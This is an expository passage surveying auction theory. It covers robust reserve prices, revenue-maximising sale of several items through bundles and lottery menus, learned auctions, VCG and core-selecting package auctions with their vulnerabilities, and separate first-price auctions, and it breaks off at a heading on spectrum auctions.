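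Suppose the next auction has two bidders. Half of all past bidders had values below the old reserve of 1, so their values are hidden, and the seller can tell from the visible bids that a higher reserve would earn less. If the seller keeps the reserve at 1, the largest loss occurs when all the hidden values are just under 1. Both bidders then fall short a quarter of the time, and the seller loses about 1/4 on average. Lowering the reserve to 2/3 reduces the largest possible average loss to 1/6. If the hidden values are just under 2/3, the seller loses a sale at that price a quarter of the time. If they are near zero, the seller charges 1/3 too little whenever exactly one bidder has a value above 1, which happens half the time. The average loss is 1/6 in either case, and any other reserve would make one of the two losses larger.

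If the seller can also assume that the hazard rate never falls, many of these hidden priors become impossible and the largest regret shrinks. For a given number of bidders and old reserve, the best choice then depends on just two estimates, the share of bidders who stayed out and the hazard rate just above the old reserve. Whenever the data leave the optimal reserve uncertain, this choice is strictly below the old reserve.

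Marla and colleagues tested their rule on eBay auctions of Palm Pilots, an early handheld computer. They compared it with the common practice of fitting a standard distribution to the visible bids and extrapolating to the hidden ones. The rule lost less revenue than every fitted distribution at two of the three reserves in the main comparison. Sellers who reused the old opening bid would have lost up to 54 percent of the optimal revenue.

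## Selling several items for revenue

Myerson's auction works because each bidder's private information is a single number. A buyer who may want two items has two values, and economists have no general formula for the best way to sell to her, even when she is the only buyer. In the simplest version of the problem, the only buyer is additive, meaning that she values a set of items at the sum of their individual values, and those individual values are independent.

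### One buyer and two items

It may seem that the seller should price each item on its own, since the value of one item has no bearing on the value of the other. Hart and Nisan (2012), in *Approximate Revenue Maximization with Multiple Items*, use small examples to show that this is wrong. Suppose each item is worth 1 or 2 with equal probability. An item sold alone earns 1 on average at a price of 1 or 2, so separate sale earns 2. If the seller offers only the pair, at a price of 3, the buyer accepts unless both her values are 1, and average revenue is 2.25. (In these examples, an indifferent buyer picks the more expensive option, which the seller could ensure with a tiny discount.)

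The bundle earns more because a high value for one item can offset a low value for the other. A buyer who values one item at 2 and the other at 1 pays her full total of 3, and only a buyer with two high values keeps a gain. Separate prices of 2 would leave every item valued at 1 unsold, while separate prices of 1 would leave the buyer a gain of 1 on every item she values at 2.

Bundling can also earn less than selling items separately. Suppose a buyer values each of two items independently at 0 or 1, with equal probability. Pricing each item at 1 earns 1 on average. Selling them only as a pair earns at most 0.75, at a price of 1, because a buyer who wants both items gets the second for free. If each item is instead equally likely to be worth 0, 1 or 2, the seller earns the most by combining the two formats, charging 2 for either item alone and 3 for both.

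| Value of each item | Separate sale | One bundle | Best menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2, equally likely | 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0, 1 or 2, equally likely | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.44 |
| Uniform on [0,1] | 0.500 | 0.544 | 0.549 |
| 1, 2 or 4, with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 | 3.33 | 3.22 | 3.39 |

With one item, buyer types can be ranked from lowest to highest value, and the seller only needs to prevent each type from imitating the one just below it. The virtual values can therefore be calculated before the mechanism is designed. With two items, a buyer who values both at 2 could imitate a buyer with values of 2 and 1 or one with values of 1 and 2, and neither of these types ranks above the other. The correction for private information depends on which imitation constrains the seller, and that can change with the prior.

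When an item is worth 1 or 2, Myerson's formula gives the low value a virtual value of zero. In the two-item problem, the analyst can assign half the buyers with two high values to each of the two mixed types they might imitate. Selling the low-value item to a mixed type then costs only half the usual rent, so its virtual value is 1/2. For a buyer with two low values, each item has a virtual value of −1/2, because all the other types might imitate her. The positive virtual values, weighted by their probabilities, add up to 2.25, and no mechanism can earn more than this. Selling the bundle at a price of 3 earns 2.25, so it is optimal.

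Such an assignment is called a flow, and the hard part is finding one that matches the revenue of an actual mechanism. Mertzanidis and Terzoglou (2024), in *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms*, searched for flows by trial and error in sales where each item has only two possible values. For several similar bidders and two different items, they needed seven flows, and which one applied depended on the number of bidders and how likely the low values were.

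### What the best menu can require

With one buyer, every mechanism amounts to a menu of options and prices. In the last row of the table, an example Hart and Nisan take from Hart and Reny, the best menu contains lotteries. The seller offers both items for 4, or a ticket costing 1 that gives the buyer an item of her choice with probability 1/2. A buyer with values of 1 and 2 buys a ticket, which is worth 1 to her. A buyer with values of 1 and 4 would gain 1 from either a ticket or the pair, so she still pays 4. If the seller replaced the tickets with single items at 2 each, this buyer would gain 2 from her favourite item and would stop buying the pair.

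For some pairs of independent items, the best menu contains infinitely many lotteries. Optimal menus also have no typical shape. *Searchable Menus* (2026) cites a proof by Lahr and Niemeyer that, arbitrarily close to any mechanism, there is one that is the only optimum for some prior. *On the Complexity of Simple and Optimal Deterministic Mechanisms* (2017) proves that finding the best menu is still computationally hard if lotteries are ruled out, even when that menu is just a price for each item and a discount on the full set.

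Hart and Reny found that the maximum possible revenue can even fall when buyers' values rise. Suppose a seller with plenty of copies of two items faces 100 buyers. 45 of them value the first item at 1 and the second at 0, 45 value the items at 1 and 2, and 10 value them at 10 and 11. The seller offers the first item for 1, the second for 2, or both for 12, and each buyer may choose only one of these. The seller earns 45 + 90 + 120 = 255.

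If the middle group's value for the first item rises from 1 to 2, these buyers would switch from the second item to the cheaper first one, and the most any menu can earn falls to 220. Revenue from selling the items separately instead rises from 210 to 220, because the revenue from an item priced on its own never falls when buyers value it more.

*Revenue Non-monotonicity in Matching Markets* (2026) points out that revenue can fall when buyers' values rise, even without complements. *Searchable Menus* restricts the seller to a narrower class of menus, where the best menu's revenue never falls when values rise. For n items, this menu has at most n tiers, each including everything in the tier below.

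### The better of separate sale and one bundle

A seller who cannot find the best menu can still compare selling the items separately with selling them as a single bundle. Either method can do badly on its own. If many items have independent values uniform on [0,1], selling them separately earns 1/4 per item. The average value per item is almost certainly close to 1/2, so a bundle priced just under half the number of items earns nearly twice as much.

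Bundling earns much less than separate sale when revenue comes from rare values of very different sizes. Suppose three items are worth 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 with probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and are otherwise worth nothing. Selling them separately at those prices earns 3 on average. A bundle has a single price, which can match the value of only one item, so it earns about 1.01.

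*A Simple and Approximately Optimal Mechanism for an Additive Buyer* (Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues, 2014) considers one additive buyer with independent values for the items. It proves that either selling the items separately or selling them all in one bundle earns at least a sixth of the optimal revenue, however many items there are.

Their proof builds on a method by Li and Yao. Let r be the total revenue from selling the items separately. Values above r form the tail, and the rest form the core. The optimal revenue is at most the average total of the core values plus the most the seller could earn from items in the tail.

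If an item contributes $2 of the $10, pricing it at $10 cannot earn more than $2 on average, so its value exceeds $10 at most 20 percent of the time. Across all items these probabilities add up to at most 1, so the tail seldom contains many items at once. When it contains one item, selling separately is already optimal. Babaioff and colleagues also account for the times when it contains several, and find that the tail contributes at most 2r, or $20.

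No core value exceeds r, and high core values are rare, so the standard deviation of their total is at most √2 times r, or about $14. If the total averages $40 or less, separate sale earns at least a quarter of that average. If it averages more, say $50, the total is predictable enough to sell the items as a bundle. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a variable can be far from its average, the total is $20 or less at most 22 percent of the time. A bundle priced at $20 therefore earns more than $15, which is also over a quarter of the average total. The core contributes at most four times the revenue of the better format and the tail at most twice, which gives the factor of six.

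The guaranteed share has since risen from 17 to 40 percent, mostly in 2026. It stood at 19 percent until an AI system built by Google researchers found a proof of 28 percent on its own. *A Bulow–Klemperer Theorem for Bundling and Improved Approximation Bounds for Simple Auctions* (Huang, 2026) raised it to 37.8 percent. *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions* (Giannakopoulos and Hahn, 2026) raised it to 40 percent and gave an example where the better format earns less than 45.7 percent. The table gives their guarantees for ten items.

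| Format | Independent values | Independent values from one common prior |
|---|---|---|
| Better of the two | 40% | 46.5% |
| Separate sale | 34% | 34% |
| One bundle | 9% | 40% |

With only two items, selling them separately is much safer. Giannakopoulos and Hahn proved that it earns at least 78.2 percent of the optimal revenue when both values come from the same prior, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Hart and Nisan had previously proved a guarantee of 73 percent.

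Regular priors also make bundling safer. Huang proved that if every item's prior is regular, a single bundle price earns at least half the optimal revenue, whatever the number of items. The proof uses a version of Bulow and Klemperer's theorem. If the seller finds a second buyer with the same priors, a second-price auction for the full bundle, without a reserve, earns at least as much as the best menu earns from one buyer. If the seller auctions the items separately, the number of bidders needed to match that menu grows with the logarithm of the number of items.

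To prove this, Huang compares the value each mechanism fails to collect. The two-bidder auction collects the smaller of the two bidders' total values, so it misses half the average gap between them. A menu for one buyer misses the buyer's gain and the value of any unsold items. Huang shows that under regular priors the menu misses at least as much as the auction does. When the values of two items are uniform on [0,1], the average total is 1. The auction misses 0.233 and earns 0.767, while the best menu earns 0.549.

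### Several buyers and other kinds of demand

With several buyers, selling the items separately or as one bundle, whichever earns more, no longer guarantees a fixed share of the optimal revenue. Suppose 100 buyers compete for 10,000 items and each buyer wants each item with a probability of 1 percent. Whoever buys the full bundle has no use for about 99 percent of it. Babaioff and colleagues construct a market of this kind in which even the best division of the items into bundles earns less than the optimum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of items.

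Entry fees solve this problem. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) credits earlier work by Yao and by Cai and co-authors with showing how to guarantee a constant fraction of the optimal revenue when buyers are additive and values are independent. The seller uses whichever earns more, selling the items separately or running a VCG auction with an entry fee for each buyer. A buyer's fee can depend on what the others report. With additive buyers, this VCG auction is a second-price auction for each item. Each buyer in the example wants about 100 items, so her total gain from the auction is far more predictable than her gain on any one of them. The fee can collect much of that total, just as a bundle price does with one buyer.

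The original rule for a single buyer extends to subadditive values, where a set of items is never worth more than the sum of its parts. It therefore covers a buyer who sees two items as substitutes, but not one who finds either item useless without the other.

*Benchmark-Tight Approximation Ratio of Simple Mechanism for a Unit-Demand Buyer* (Jin and Lu, 2024) proves that when a buyer wants only one of the items on offer, the seller can price each item separately, without bundles, and earn at least a third of what the best menu of lotteries could earn. The analysis treats the buyer's values for n items like the values of n buyers for one item. The item prices are set in the same way as posted prices based on the prophet inequality, by applying a common threshold to ironed virtual values.

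Private budgets make the problem harder. *Evaluating the Performance of Approximation Mechanisms under Budget Constraints* (Carbajal and Mu'alem, 2026) studies the sale of a single item to a buyer who knows both her value and her budget. If both lie in a known range above zero, a fairly short menu can bring revenue as close to the optimum as the seller likes. Without such limits, no finite menu guarantees any positive share of the optimal revenue, even when the buyer's value and budget are independent.

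### Correlated values

The rule about selling items separately or as a bundle requires the buyer's values for the items to be independent. *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods* (2013) proves that when values can be arbitrarily correlated, no fixed number of menu options guarantees a positive fraction of the optimal revenue, even with two items. With independent values, a finite menu can get as close to the optimal revenue as the seller likes.

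A seller who knows how the values are correlated may therefore gain a great deal from a complicated menu. Carroll proved in 2017 that selling each item separately is optimal for a seller who knows only the prior for each item and judges each mechanism by its revenue under the worst correlation those priors allow. *Optimality of Separate Selling with Finite-Support Values* (Mikami, 2026) summarises this result.

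In the example of items worth 1 or 2, separate prices earn 2 whatever the correlation, because each item's sales depend only on its own prior. A bundle price of 3 earns 2.25 if the values are independent and 3 if one is always high when the other is low. If the two values are always equal, it earns only 1.5, because half of all buyers value the pair at 2 and don't buy. Even the best menu earns only 2 in that case, so no mechanism can guarantee more than selling separately does.

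This is a good reason to sell the items separately when the seller doesn't know how buyers' values for them are correlated. If past sales show that buyers who value one item highly tend to care little for the other, the seller can rule out the worst case, and the reason is weak.

### Auctions with an exact solution

In 2026 economists and computer scientists solved several multi-item problems exactly. Mikami asked when separate sale is optimal for two or more similar buyers with independent values, each with finitely many possible levels. Let V and v be an item's highest and second-highest possible values, and let P and p be their probabilities. If the priors are regular and at least two items can have a positive value below their highest, separate sale is optimal exactly when the sum over all items of

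p·v / (P·(V − v))

is at most 1. If each item is worth 1 or V with equal probability, each adds 1/(V − 1) to the sum. Two items therefore require V to be at least 3, and ten require it to be at least 11. Values of 1 and 2 fail the test. Adding buyers does not relax the condition, although the loss from separate sale shrinks towards zero as their number grows.

*Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (Liu, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an explicit optimal auction for any number of buyers and items when each buyer's value for each item is either high or low, drawn independently from the same distribution. The auction sells each item that at least one buyer values highly to one of those buyers. It sells all the remaining items together, at a discount, to the buyer with the most items that only she values highly, provided she has enough of them.

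In one auction, two buyers compete for three items, each worth 1 or 2 to each buyer with equal probability. If one buyer's values are 2, 1 and 1 and the other's are all 1, the first buyer gets all three items for 4, her full value. If her values were 2, 2 and 1, she would still pay 4 and gain 1. If neither buyer has a value of 2, the seller keeps all three items. The auction is truthful and uses no lotteries, and no truthful auction with lotteries earns more.

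Liu and colleagues also proved that the general problem is #P-hard when the number of possible values can grow, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to problems whose individual solutions are easy to check. It remains #P-hard with a single buyer, and also with only two items. In their single-buyer examples, the optimal mechanism sells the items as a bundle at the better of two known prices. Choosing the better price is hard because it depends on how many combinations of item values add up to at least the higher price.

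For continuous values, *Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items* (Okada and Mikami, 2026) solved a case with two bidders and two items. All four values are independent and uniform on [c, c + 1], with c at least 91/15, or about 6.07. When every value is this high, the seller loses a lot of revenue by withholding an item. Mertzanidis and Terzoglou had shown that, with one buyer and finitely many possible values, full bundling is optimal once all values are high enough. With two bidders, the seller may also want to split the items between them.

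The optimal auction ranks allocations by total value, after subtracting 1/3 if the items go to different bidders. A bidder can buy one item for her rival's value for it plus 1/3, or both items for her rival's total value. The seller also sets a reserve price for the pair, slightly above 2c.

For example, when c = 7, one bidder might value the two items at 7.9 and 7.2, and the other at 7.3 and 7.6. Each bidder values one of the items by over 1/3 more than the other bidder does, so each wins that item. The first bidder pays 7.63 and the second pays 7.53. If the second bidder valued the second item at 7.4 instead, the first bidder would get both items for 14.7, even though she values the second item less than her rival does. Separate second-price auctions would earn 14.5 in either case.

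For c = 7, separate auctions earn 14.667 on average, a second-price auction for the pair earns 14.767, and the optimal auction earns 14.786. Nearly all of the gain over separate sale therefore comes from bundling. The reserve adds only about 0.00003, but the auction would not be optimal without it.

Okada and Mikami checked their main theorem, including the revenue formula, in the proof assistant Lean. The split penalty of 1/3 is optimal for every c if the seller must sell both items. If the seller may keep the items, their theorem does not identify the optimal auction for lower values of c, including the textbook case of values uniform on [0,1].

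### Auctions found by computation

A seller can also use a computer to find a good auction. If each bidder's value for an item can take only finitely many levels, the best mechanism is the solution to a linear program. Its variables are the winning probabilities and payments for every combination of reports, and its constraints ensure that no bidder gains by lying. With two items and ten possible values for each, a bidder has 100 possible reports, so two bidders produce 10,000 combinations and about two million constraints. Three bidders and three items produce a billion combinations and about three trillion constraints.

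Neural networks avoid listing every combination. RegretNet, which Dütting and co-authors developed, trains on random draws from the prior to learn a rule that picks winners and sets payments based on the bids. The training rewards revenue and penalises regret, which is the most a bidder could gain by lying. Some regret usually remains, so the auction is only approximately truthful.

GemNet, by Wang and co-authors, builds a menu for each bidder from the other bidders' reports, then gives her the option that is best according to her own report. Her report cannot change the menu, so she has no reason to lie. A further step adjusts the menus so that no two bidders choose the same item.

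*Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) reports that its learned auctions offered relatively few menu options, even when lotteries raised revenue.

Training can stall at a mediocre auction, so even when a trained auction earns a lot, we can't tell from its revenue how much more the best auction would earn. In *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) compute upper limits on revenue from flows like the one that proved the bundle at 3 optimal. Every valid flow gives an upper limit, and better flows give lower limits. A flow is valid only if the probability entering each type equals the probability leaving it, and even a small imbalance would make the limit worthless. They therefore designed a neural network that can produce only balanced flows, then trained it to lower the limit.

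GemNet's auctions are close to optimal in small sales. The revenue ceiling is within 1.8 percent of GemNet's revenue with two bidders and two items, and within 3.7 percent with three bidders and two items. RegretNet's reported revenue sometimes exceeds the ceiling for truthful auctions, so its figures overstate what a truthful auction would earn.

These certificates apply to additive bidders whose values are uniform over a continuous range. In this setting, Jiang and colleagues can convert a ceiling computed on a coarse grid of values into one for the full range. For other continuous priors, they prove only that the computed figure approaches a valid ceiling as the grid becomes finer.

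## Package bidding and the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction

Economists know the revenue-maximising way to sell several items only in special cases. For a seller who wants to maximise welfare instead, the VCG auction does so for any number of items and bidders, even when the items are complements. In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom (2004) ask why a design so popular among academics is so rarely used.

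### How the auction works

Each bidder reports a value for every set of items she might win. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each winner pays the loss she causes the other bidders. This loss is the highest total value they could have had without her, minus the total value they get in the chosen allocation. With one item, the winner's payment equals the second-highest bid. With several identical units, a bidder who wins two pays the sum of her rivals' two highest losing bids, so she pays 23 if those bids are 12 and 11.

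To see that the auction is truthful, let α be the highest total value her rivals could have without her, and R the total they get in the chosen allocation, both according to their own reports. She pays α − R. If v is her true value for the items she wins, her utility is

v − (α − R) = (v + R) − α.

Her report cannot change α, so she wants the allocation that maximises v + R. If she reports her true values, the auctioneer chooses that allocation, so no false report can do better, whatever the others report. If everyone is honest, the auction maximises welfare. An honest bidder also never loses by taking part, since the auctioneer could have given her nothing and achieved a total of α.

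Ausubel and Milgrom credit Green, Laffont and Holmström with proving, under weak assumptions, that the VCG auction is the only truthful auction that always maximises welfare and charges losing bidders nothing. If bidders' values are independent, any auction that always maximises welfare in Bayesian equilibrium and charges losers nothing earns the same on average as the VCG auction, so relaxing truthfulness does not help the seller.

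### Two winners who pay nothing

Suppose bidder 1 values items A and B together at 2 and either alone at 0. Bidder 2 values A at 2, and bidder 3 values B at 2. The auctioneer gives A to bidder 2 and B to bidder 3, for a total value of 4. Without bidder 2, the other bidders could get a total value of at most 2, which they already get because bidder 3 wins B. Bidder 2 therefore causes them no loss and pays nothing. The same holds for bidder 3, so the seller earns nothing.

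In Ausubel and Milgrom's version, the items are two spectrum licences. If the government sold them as a single lot, three bidders would each be willing to pay $2 billion, and an ascending auction would raise about that much.

Without bidder 3, bidders 1 and 2 would tie and the winner would pay 2, so adding bidder 3 lowers revenue from 2 to zero. Raising a bid can also lower revenue. If bidder 3 reports a value of x, between 0 and 2, bidder 2 pays 2 − x and bidder 3 pays nothing, so each dollar bidder 3 adds to her bid lowers revenue by a dollar. A seller who saw these bids would gain by disqualifying bidder 3. Day and Milgrom (2007), in *Core-Selecting Package Auctions*, note that sellers can often do this; in US spectrum auctions, for example, officials check the winners' qualifications in detail only after the bidding.

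Losing bidders can also gain by acting together. If bidders 2 and 3 value their items at only 0.5 each, bidder 1 should win, and does if everyone bids honestly. But if bidders 2 and 3 both bid 2, they win and pay nothing. Each relies on the other to exaggerate, because if bidder 3 bids 0.5 while bidder 2 bids 2, they still win, but bidder 2 pays 1.5 for an item worth 0.5 to her.

A bidder who can enter under two names doesn't need a partner. Suppose one firm values either item at 0.5 and the pair at 1. Under its own name, it loses to bidder 1. If it registers as two firms and each bids 2 for one item, it wins both and pays nothing. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara first analysed this trick, with anonymous internet auctions in mind, and called it false-name bidding. Day and Milgrom point out that large telephone companies, including AT&T, T-Mobile and Sprint, have at times had contracts with or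 financial interests in several bidders in the same US spectrum auction.

The same prices discourage useful mergers. If bidders 2 and 3 merged before the sale, the merged firm would pay 2 to outbid bidder 1, whereas separately they would pay nothing. They would therefore merge only if working together made the two items worth at least 2 more to them, even though any increase would raise welfare.

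All these faults depend on bidder 1 wanting only the pair. If she instead valued either item alone at 1 and both at 2, bidders 2 and 3 would still win, but each would pay 1. Ausubel and Milgrom show that none of the faults can occur if every bidder sees the items as substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one item never makes her want less of another. If even one bidder does not see them as substitutes, the other bidders can have values that produce every one of the faults.

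Two further problems have nothing to do with complements:

- Bidders may pay different prices for the same thing. Suppose two bidders compete for two identical items and each bids 12 for one. For both items, the first bids 13 and the second bids 20. Each wins one item, but the first pays 8 and the second pays 1.
- The proof assumes that bidders can afford to bid their values. Suppose a firm values one licence at $1 billion and two at $2 billion but cannot bid more than $1.2 billion. A rival bids $0.8 billion for one licence. If nobody else bids, the firm can win both, but only if its bid for a single licence is below $0.4 billion. If a third bidder offers $1.1 billion for one, the firm must bid more than $0.8 billion for a single licence to win anything. Its best bid now depends on what others do.

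### Reports and computation

The number of values a bidder must report doubles with each further item, and spectrum sales can involve hundreds of licences.

The computing problem would remain even if bidders' reports were short. Suppose each bidder wants one publicly known set of items and reports only how much that set is worth to it. The auctioneer must still find the most valuable group of bidders whose sets do not overlap. This problem is NP-hard, and with 50 bidders there are more than a quadrillion possible groups. The auctioneer must then solve the problem again for each winner, with that winner left out, to calculate the payments.

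In practice the difficulty varies from sale to sale. Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025), in *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, say that modern software can generally choose the winners routinely, although nobody could compute VCG outcomes for the auction that bought back US television spectrum. Buyers have used other kinds of package auction to procure school milk in Chile and bus services in London. Ausubel and Milgrom conclude that complexity cannot be the only reason the VCG auction is rare, and call its low revenue a decisive objection for most applications.

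An auctioneer who cannot find the best allocation might settle for a good one and charge VCG payments. But the auction is then usually not truthful, because a bidder may gain by misreporting if that leads the auctioneer to a better allocation. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen describe a safer method, in which the auctioneer limits the possible allocations before seeing any bids and then finds the best of those. With ten bidders and a million identical units, for example, the auctioneer could sell only in blocks of 10,000. Dobzinski and Nisan proved that this auction remains truthful and achieves at least 50 percent of the maximum welfare, even if the units are worthless to a bidder who doesn't get a large quantity.

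### Payments that leave no group with a better offer

In the example, bidder 1 offered 2 for items that the seller gave away. This outcome lies outside the core, because the seller and bidder 1 could both do better by making their own deal. Given the same bids, a core-selecting auction chooses the same winners as the VCG auction, but sets payments high enough that no group of bidders could offer the seller a better deal.

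Core-selecting payments extend the VCG payment from single winners to groups. Every group of winners must together pay at least the loss it causes everyone else. In the example, bidders 2 and 3 together deprive bidder 1 of a value of 2, so their payments must add up to at least 2. A common version finds the lowest total the core allows, then divides it as close to the VCG payments as possible within the core. Here bidders 2 and 3 would pay 1 each. Several governments have used core-selecting payments in spectrum auctions.

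Core payments also remove most of the gain from false names. The firm that registered twice would now pay 2 for a pair it values at 1. Day and Milgrom proved that an auction that maximises total reported value is core-selecting if and only if a bidder using false names can never earn more than she would by bidding honestly under one name in a VCG auction.

The repair gives some bidders a reason to bid below their true values. Suppose bidder 3 honestly bids 2. If bidder 2 also bids 2, she pays 1. If she bids only 0.1, they still beat bidder 1, but she pays 0.05 and bidder 3 pays 1.95. Each therefore wants the other to pay most of what it takes to beat bidder 1, but if both bid too low, they lose. Day and Milgrom show that by misreporting, a bidder can gain at most the difference between her core payment and her VCG payment, so rules that minimize revenue within the core give bidders the least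 reason to misreport.

Goeree and Lien (2016), in *On the impossibility of core-selecting auctions*, calculated how much bidders would shade their bids when they do not know one another's values. In their example, two local bidders each want one item and have values uniform on [0,1], and a global bidder wants the pair and has a value uniform on [0,2]. The global bidder does best to be honest. Raising a local bid b slightly, by ε, has two effects:

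- With probability ε/2, it turns a loss into a win. The bidder then pays about b, so she gains v − b.
- If she would have won anyway, it may raise her payment by ε/2, because the rule splits part of the cost of beating the global bidder between the two local bidders. On average, the probability of this is half the other local bidder's expected bid.

The two effects balance when v − b equals half the other local bidder's expected bid. In equilibrium, each local bidder therefore bids 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17, below her value, and bids zero if her value is lower than that. Compared with the VCG auction, welfare is 2 percent lower and revenue is 9 percent lower. Measured by bidders' true values, the outcome is on average 26 percent further from the core, because the payments are in the core only according to the bids, and the local bidders bid below their values.

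No other auction can solve this problem in their model, where bidders' values are independent. A bidder's VCG utility is the highest she can get at any outcome in the core. An auction that always reached the true core would maximise welfare, so by the reasoning behind revenue equivalence it would give her the same average utility as the VCG auction. Since her utility could never exceed the VCG level, it would have to equal that level in almost every case. An auction can therefore reach the true core only when the VCG auction does.

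Goeree and Lien acknowledge that a core-selecting auction can do better than the VCG auction if the local bidders' values are strongly correlated, so core payments do not always reduce revenue. In *Improving Efficiency Using Reserve Prices*, Sano (2015) studies a related auction with the same kinds of bidders, where local bidders with low values bid zero if there is no reserve price. Sano finds that setting a reserve price for the local bidders improves both welfare and revenue.

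Knowledge about the bidders can also help the seller. Suppose the seller is certain that bidders 2 and 3 each value their item at 1 or more. Prasad and colleagues study an auction that measures each bidder's contribution against the lowest value she could have, instead of against zero. If bidder 2's value were 1, the highest total would be 3 instead of 4. The auction charges her 3 minus the 2 that bidder 3 receives, or 1. Bidder 3 also pays 1, so revenue is 2 and the outcome is in the core. Honest bidding is still best for both bidders. But if the seller is wrong about the lowest values, an honest bidder may pay more than her item is worth to her.

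Even with core payments, revenue can still fall as bids rise. Day and Milgrom argued that charging the lowest total in the core would prevent this. A later comment with the same main title, *Core-selecting package auctions* (2010), proved that with three or more items, no core-selecting auction that minimizes bidders' incentive to misreport can prevent it for all values. With two items, revenue never falls as bids rise.

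The role of substitutes also changes if bidders can sell items as well as buy them. Rostek and Yoder (2025), in *Reallocative Auctions and Core Selection*, show that an auction may then fail to reach the core even with a single good, and may reach it even when all bidders see the goods as complements.

### Selling each item separately

The opposite approach is to avoid packages and run a separate first-price auction for every item at the same time, so that a bidder submits only one number per item. Roughgarden (2014) describes the danger for a telephone company that needs licences for all of California. The company could win licences for only part of the state, which would be useless to it. Economists call this the exposure problem.

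Suppose the state is divided into a northern and a southern licence, and the company values the pair at 10. If it bids 5 for each and rivals bid 3 for the north and 6 for the south, it pays 5 for a northern licence it cannot use. If it bids less to limit this risk, it may lose both licences, even though it values the pair at more than the 9 its rivals would pay in total. A package bid removes the risk of winning only one licence because the company wins either both or neither.

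Selling items separately can also lose welfare when there are no complements, because a bidder may bid for fewer items than she wants in order to keep prices down. A firm that values each of two licences at 10 may leave one to a rival who values it at 8 if this makes the other much cheaper. Welfare is then 18 instead of 20. Theorists have proved limits on how large such losses can be.

The reasoning is simplest when each bidder's values for the items add up and all bidders know them. A bidder who values an item at 8, and who should win it under the welfare-maximizing allocation, could bid 4. If every rival bid is below 4, she wins and gains 4. Otherwise the item already sells for at least 4. Either way, her gain from this bid plus the item's price is at least 4. In equilibrium, her utility is at least what she would get by bidding this way on every item she should win. Summed over bidders,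 this means that the auction's welfare, which equals the bidders' utilities plus the seller's revenue, is at least half the maximum. Using a carefully chosen random bid in the argument instead of 4 raises the guarantee to 63 percent.

Feldman, Fu, Gravin and Lucier proved in 2013 that the 50 percent guarantee holds much more widely. It applies to every Bayesian equilibrium, as long as values are independent across bidders and subadditive, meaning that no set is worth more than the sum of its parts. The 63 percent guarantee extends to submodular values, where an extra item never adds more value to a set than to a smaller set within it. Roughgarden, in *Near-Optimal Equilibria*, credits this result to Syrgkanis and Tardos.

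When items are complements, selling them in separate auctions can have equilibria that achieve less than 1 percent of the maximum welfare. Roughgarden's *Barriers to Near-Optimal Equilibria* showed that no redesign can fix this while bids stay short. In the table, m is the number of items, and an auction is simple if the length of a bid, counted in numbers, grows no faster than some fixed power of m.

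| Bidders' values | Share guaranteed by separate first-price auctions | Most that any simple auction can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Submodular | 63% | At most 82% |
| Subadditive | 50% | 50% |
| Unrestricted | No fixed share | About 1/√m, ignoring constants |

The proof relies on the fact that a set of bidding plans close to an equilibrium can be described in a short message. Suppose a simple auction always achieved more than half the maximum welfare when values are subadditive. Someone could announce such a set of plans, and each bidder would check privately that she could gain almost nothing by changing her own plan, then state her expected value from the outcome. The sum of these values would show whether the best allocation for n bidders is worth 2n or only n + 1. Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira had already proved that distinguishing these cases can require a number of messages that grows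 exponentially with the number of items, so no simple auction can guarantee more than half the maximum welfare.

### When package bids are worth their complexity

Roughgarden (2014) concludes that flexible package bidding is crucial when items are complements, but not otherwise. Simple auctions guarantee half the maximum welfare when items are not complements, but have no fixed guarantee when they are. However, both parts of this rule depend on an assumption about how bidders behave in equilibrium.

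The case against selling items separately depends on equilibria in which bidders randomise. Roughgarden notes that any equilibrium of separate first-price auctions in which nobody randomises maximises welfare, however complex the bidders' values are. With complements, such an equilibrium often does not exist. Suppose one bidder values two items together at 3 and has no use for just one, while another wants either one for 2. The first bidder should win both, but to keep her rival from taking one she would have to bid about 2 for each, or 4 in total, which is more than the pair is worth to her. If she stays out, the rival can take an item for almost nothing, and she then gains by bidding again. No fixed pair of bids is stable, so the bidders randomise, and the first bidder sometimes pays for a single item she cannot use. In a VCG auction she would win both for 2.

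The proofs also allow approximate equilibria, where a bidder could still gain a tiny amount by changing her bid. Roughgarden argues that this is reasonable because every known method of proving a welfare guarantee also covers approximate equilibria. A guarantee that failed when bidders made tiny mistakes would be of little use to a seller.

The 50 percent guarantee for separate sale holds only if bidders find an equilibrium. With 100 items, each bidder has to choose 100 bids together, and her best choice depends on the plans of all her rivals. The theorem also does not cover bidders whose values are correlated, as those of rival telephone companies often are.

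The impossibility result doesn't show that any practical package auction performs well. The VCG auction would maximise welfare, but it has the faults described above. Core-selecting auctions depend on equilibrium bidding as much as separate auctions do. Prasad and colleagues report that studies of equilibrium bidding in core-selecting auctions have generally covered only sales with fewer than ten items and ten bidders. The 2 percent loss in Goeree and Lien's example is encouraging, but their sale had only two items and three bidders.

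The bound of about 1/√m comes from sales with many items, any of which may be complements. A seller often knows more about which items belong together, and Day and Milgrom suggest using that knowledge to restrict bids to the packages that make sense. If the only likely complements among 20 licences are ten regional groups, a bidder can report 30 numbers instead of a million. The impossibility result does not apply to such a sale, although a bidder who needs a combination the seller left out still faces the exposure problem.

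## Ascending auctions for spectrum licences

In the auctions that made spectrum sales famous, companies bid openly on separate licences and raised the prices over many rounds. These auctions did not use package bids, which protect a telephone company from winning only part of what it needs.

### Hearings, lotteries and sealed bids

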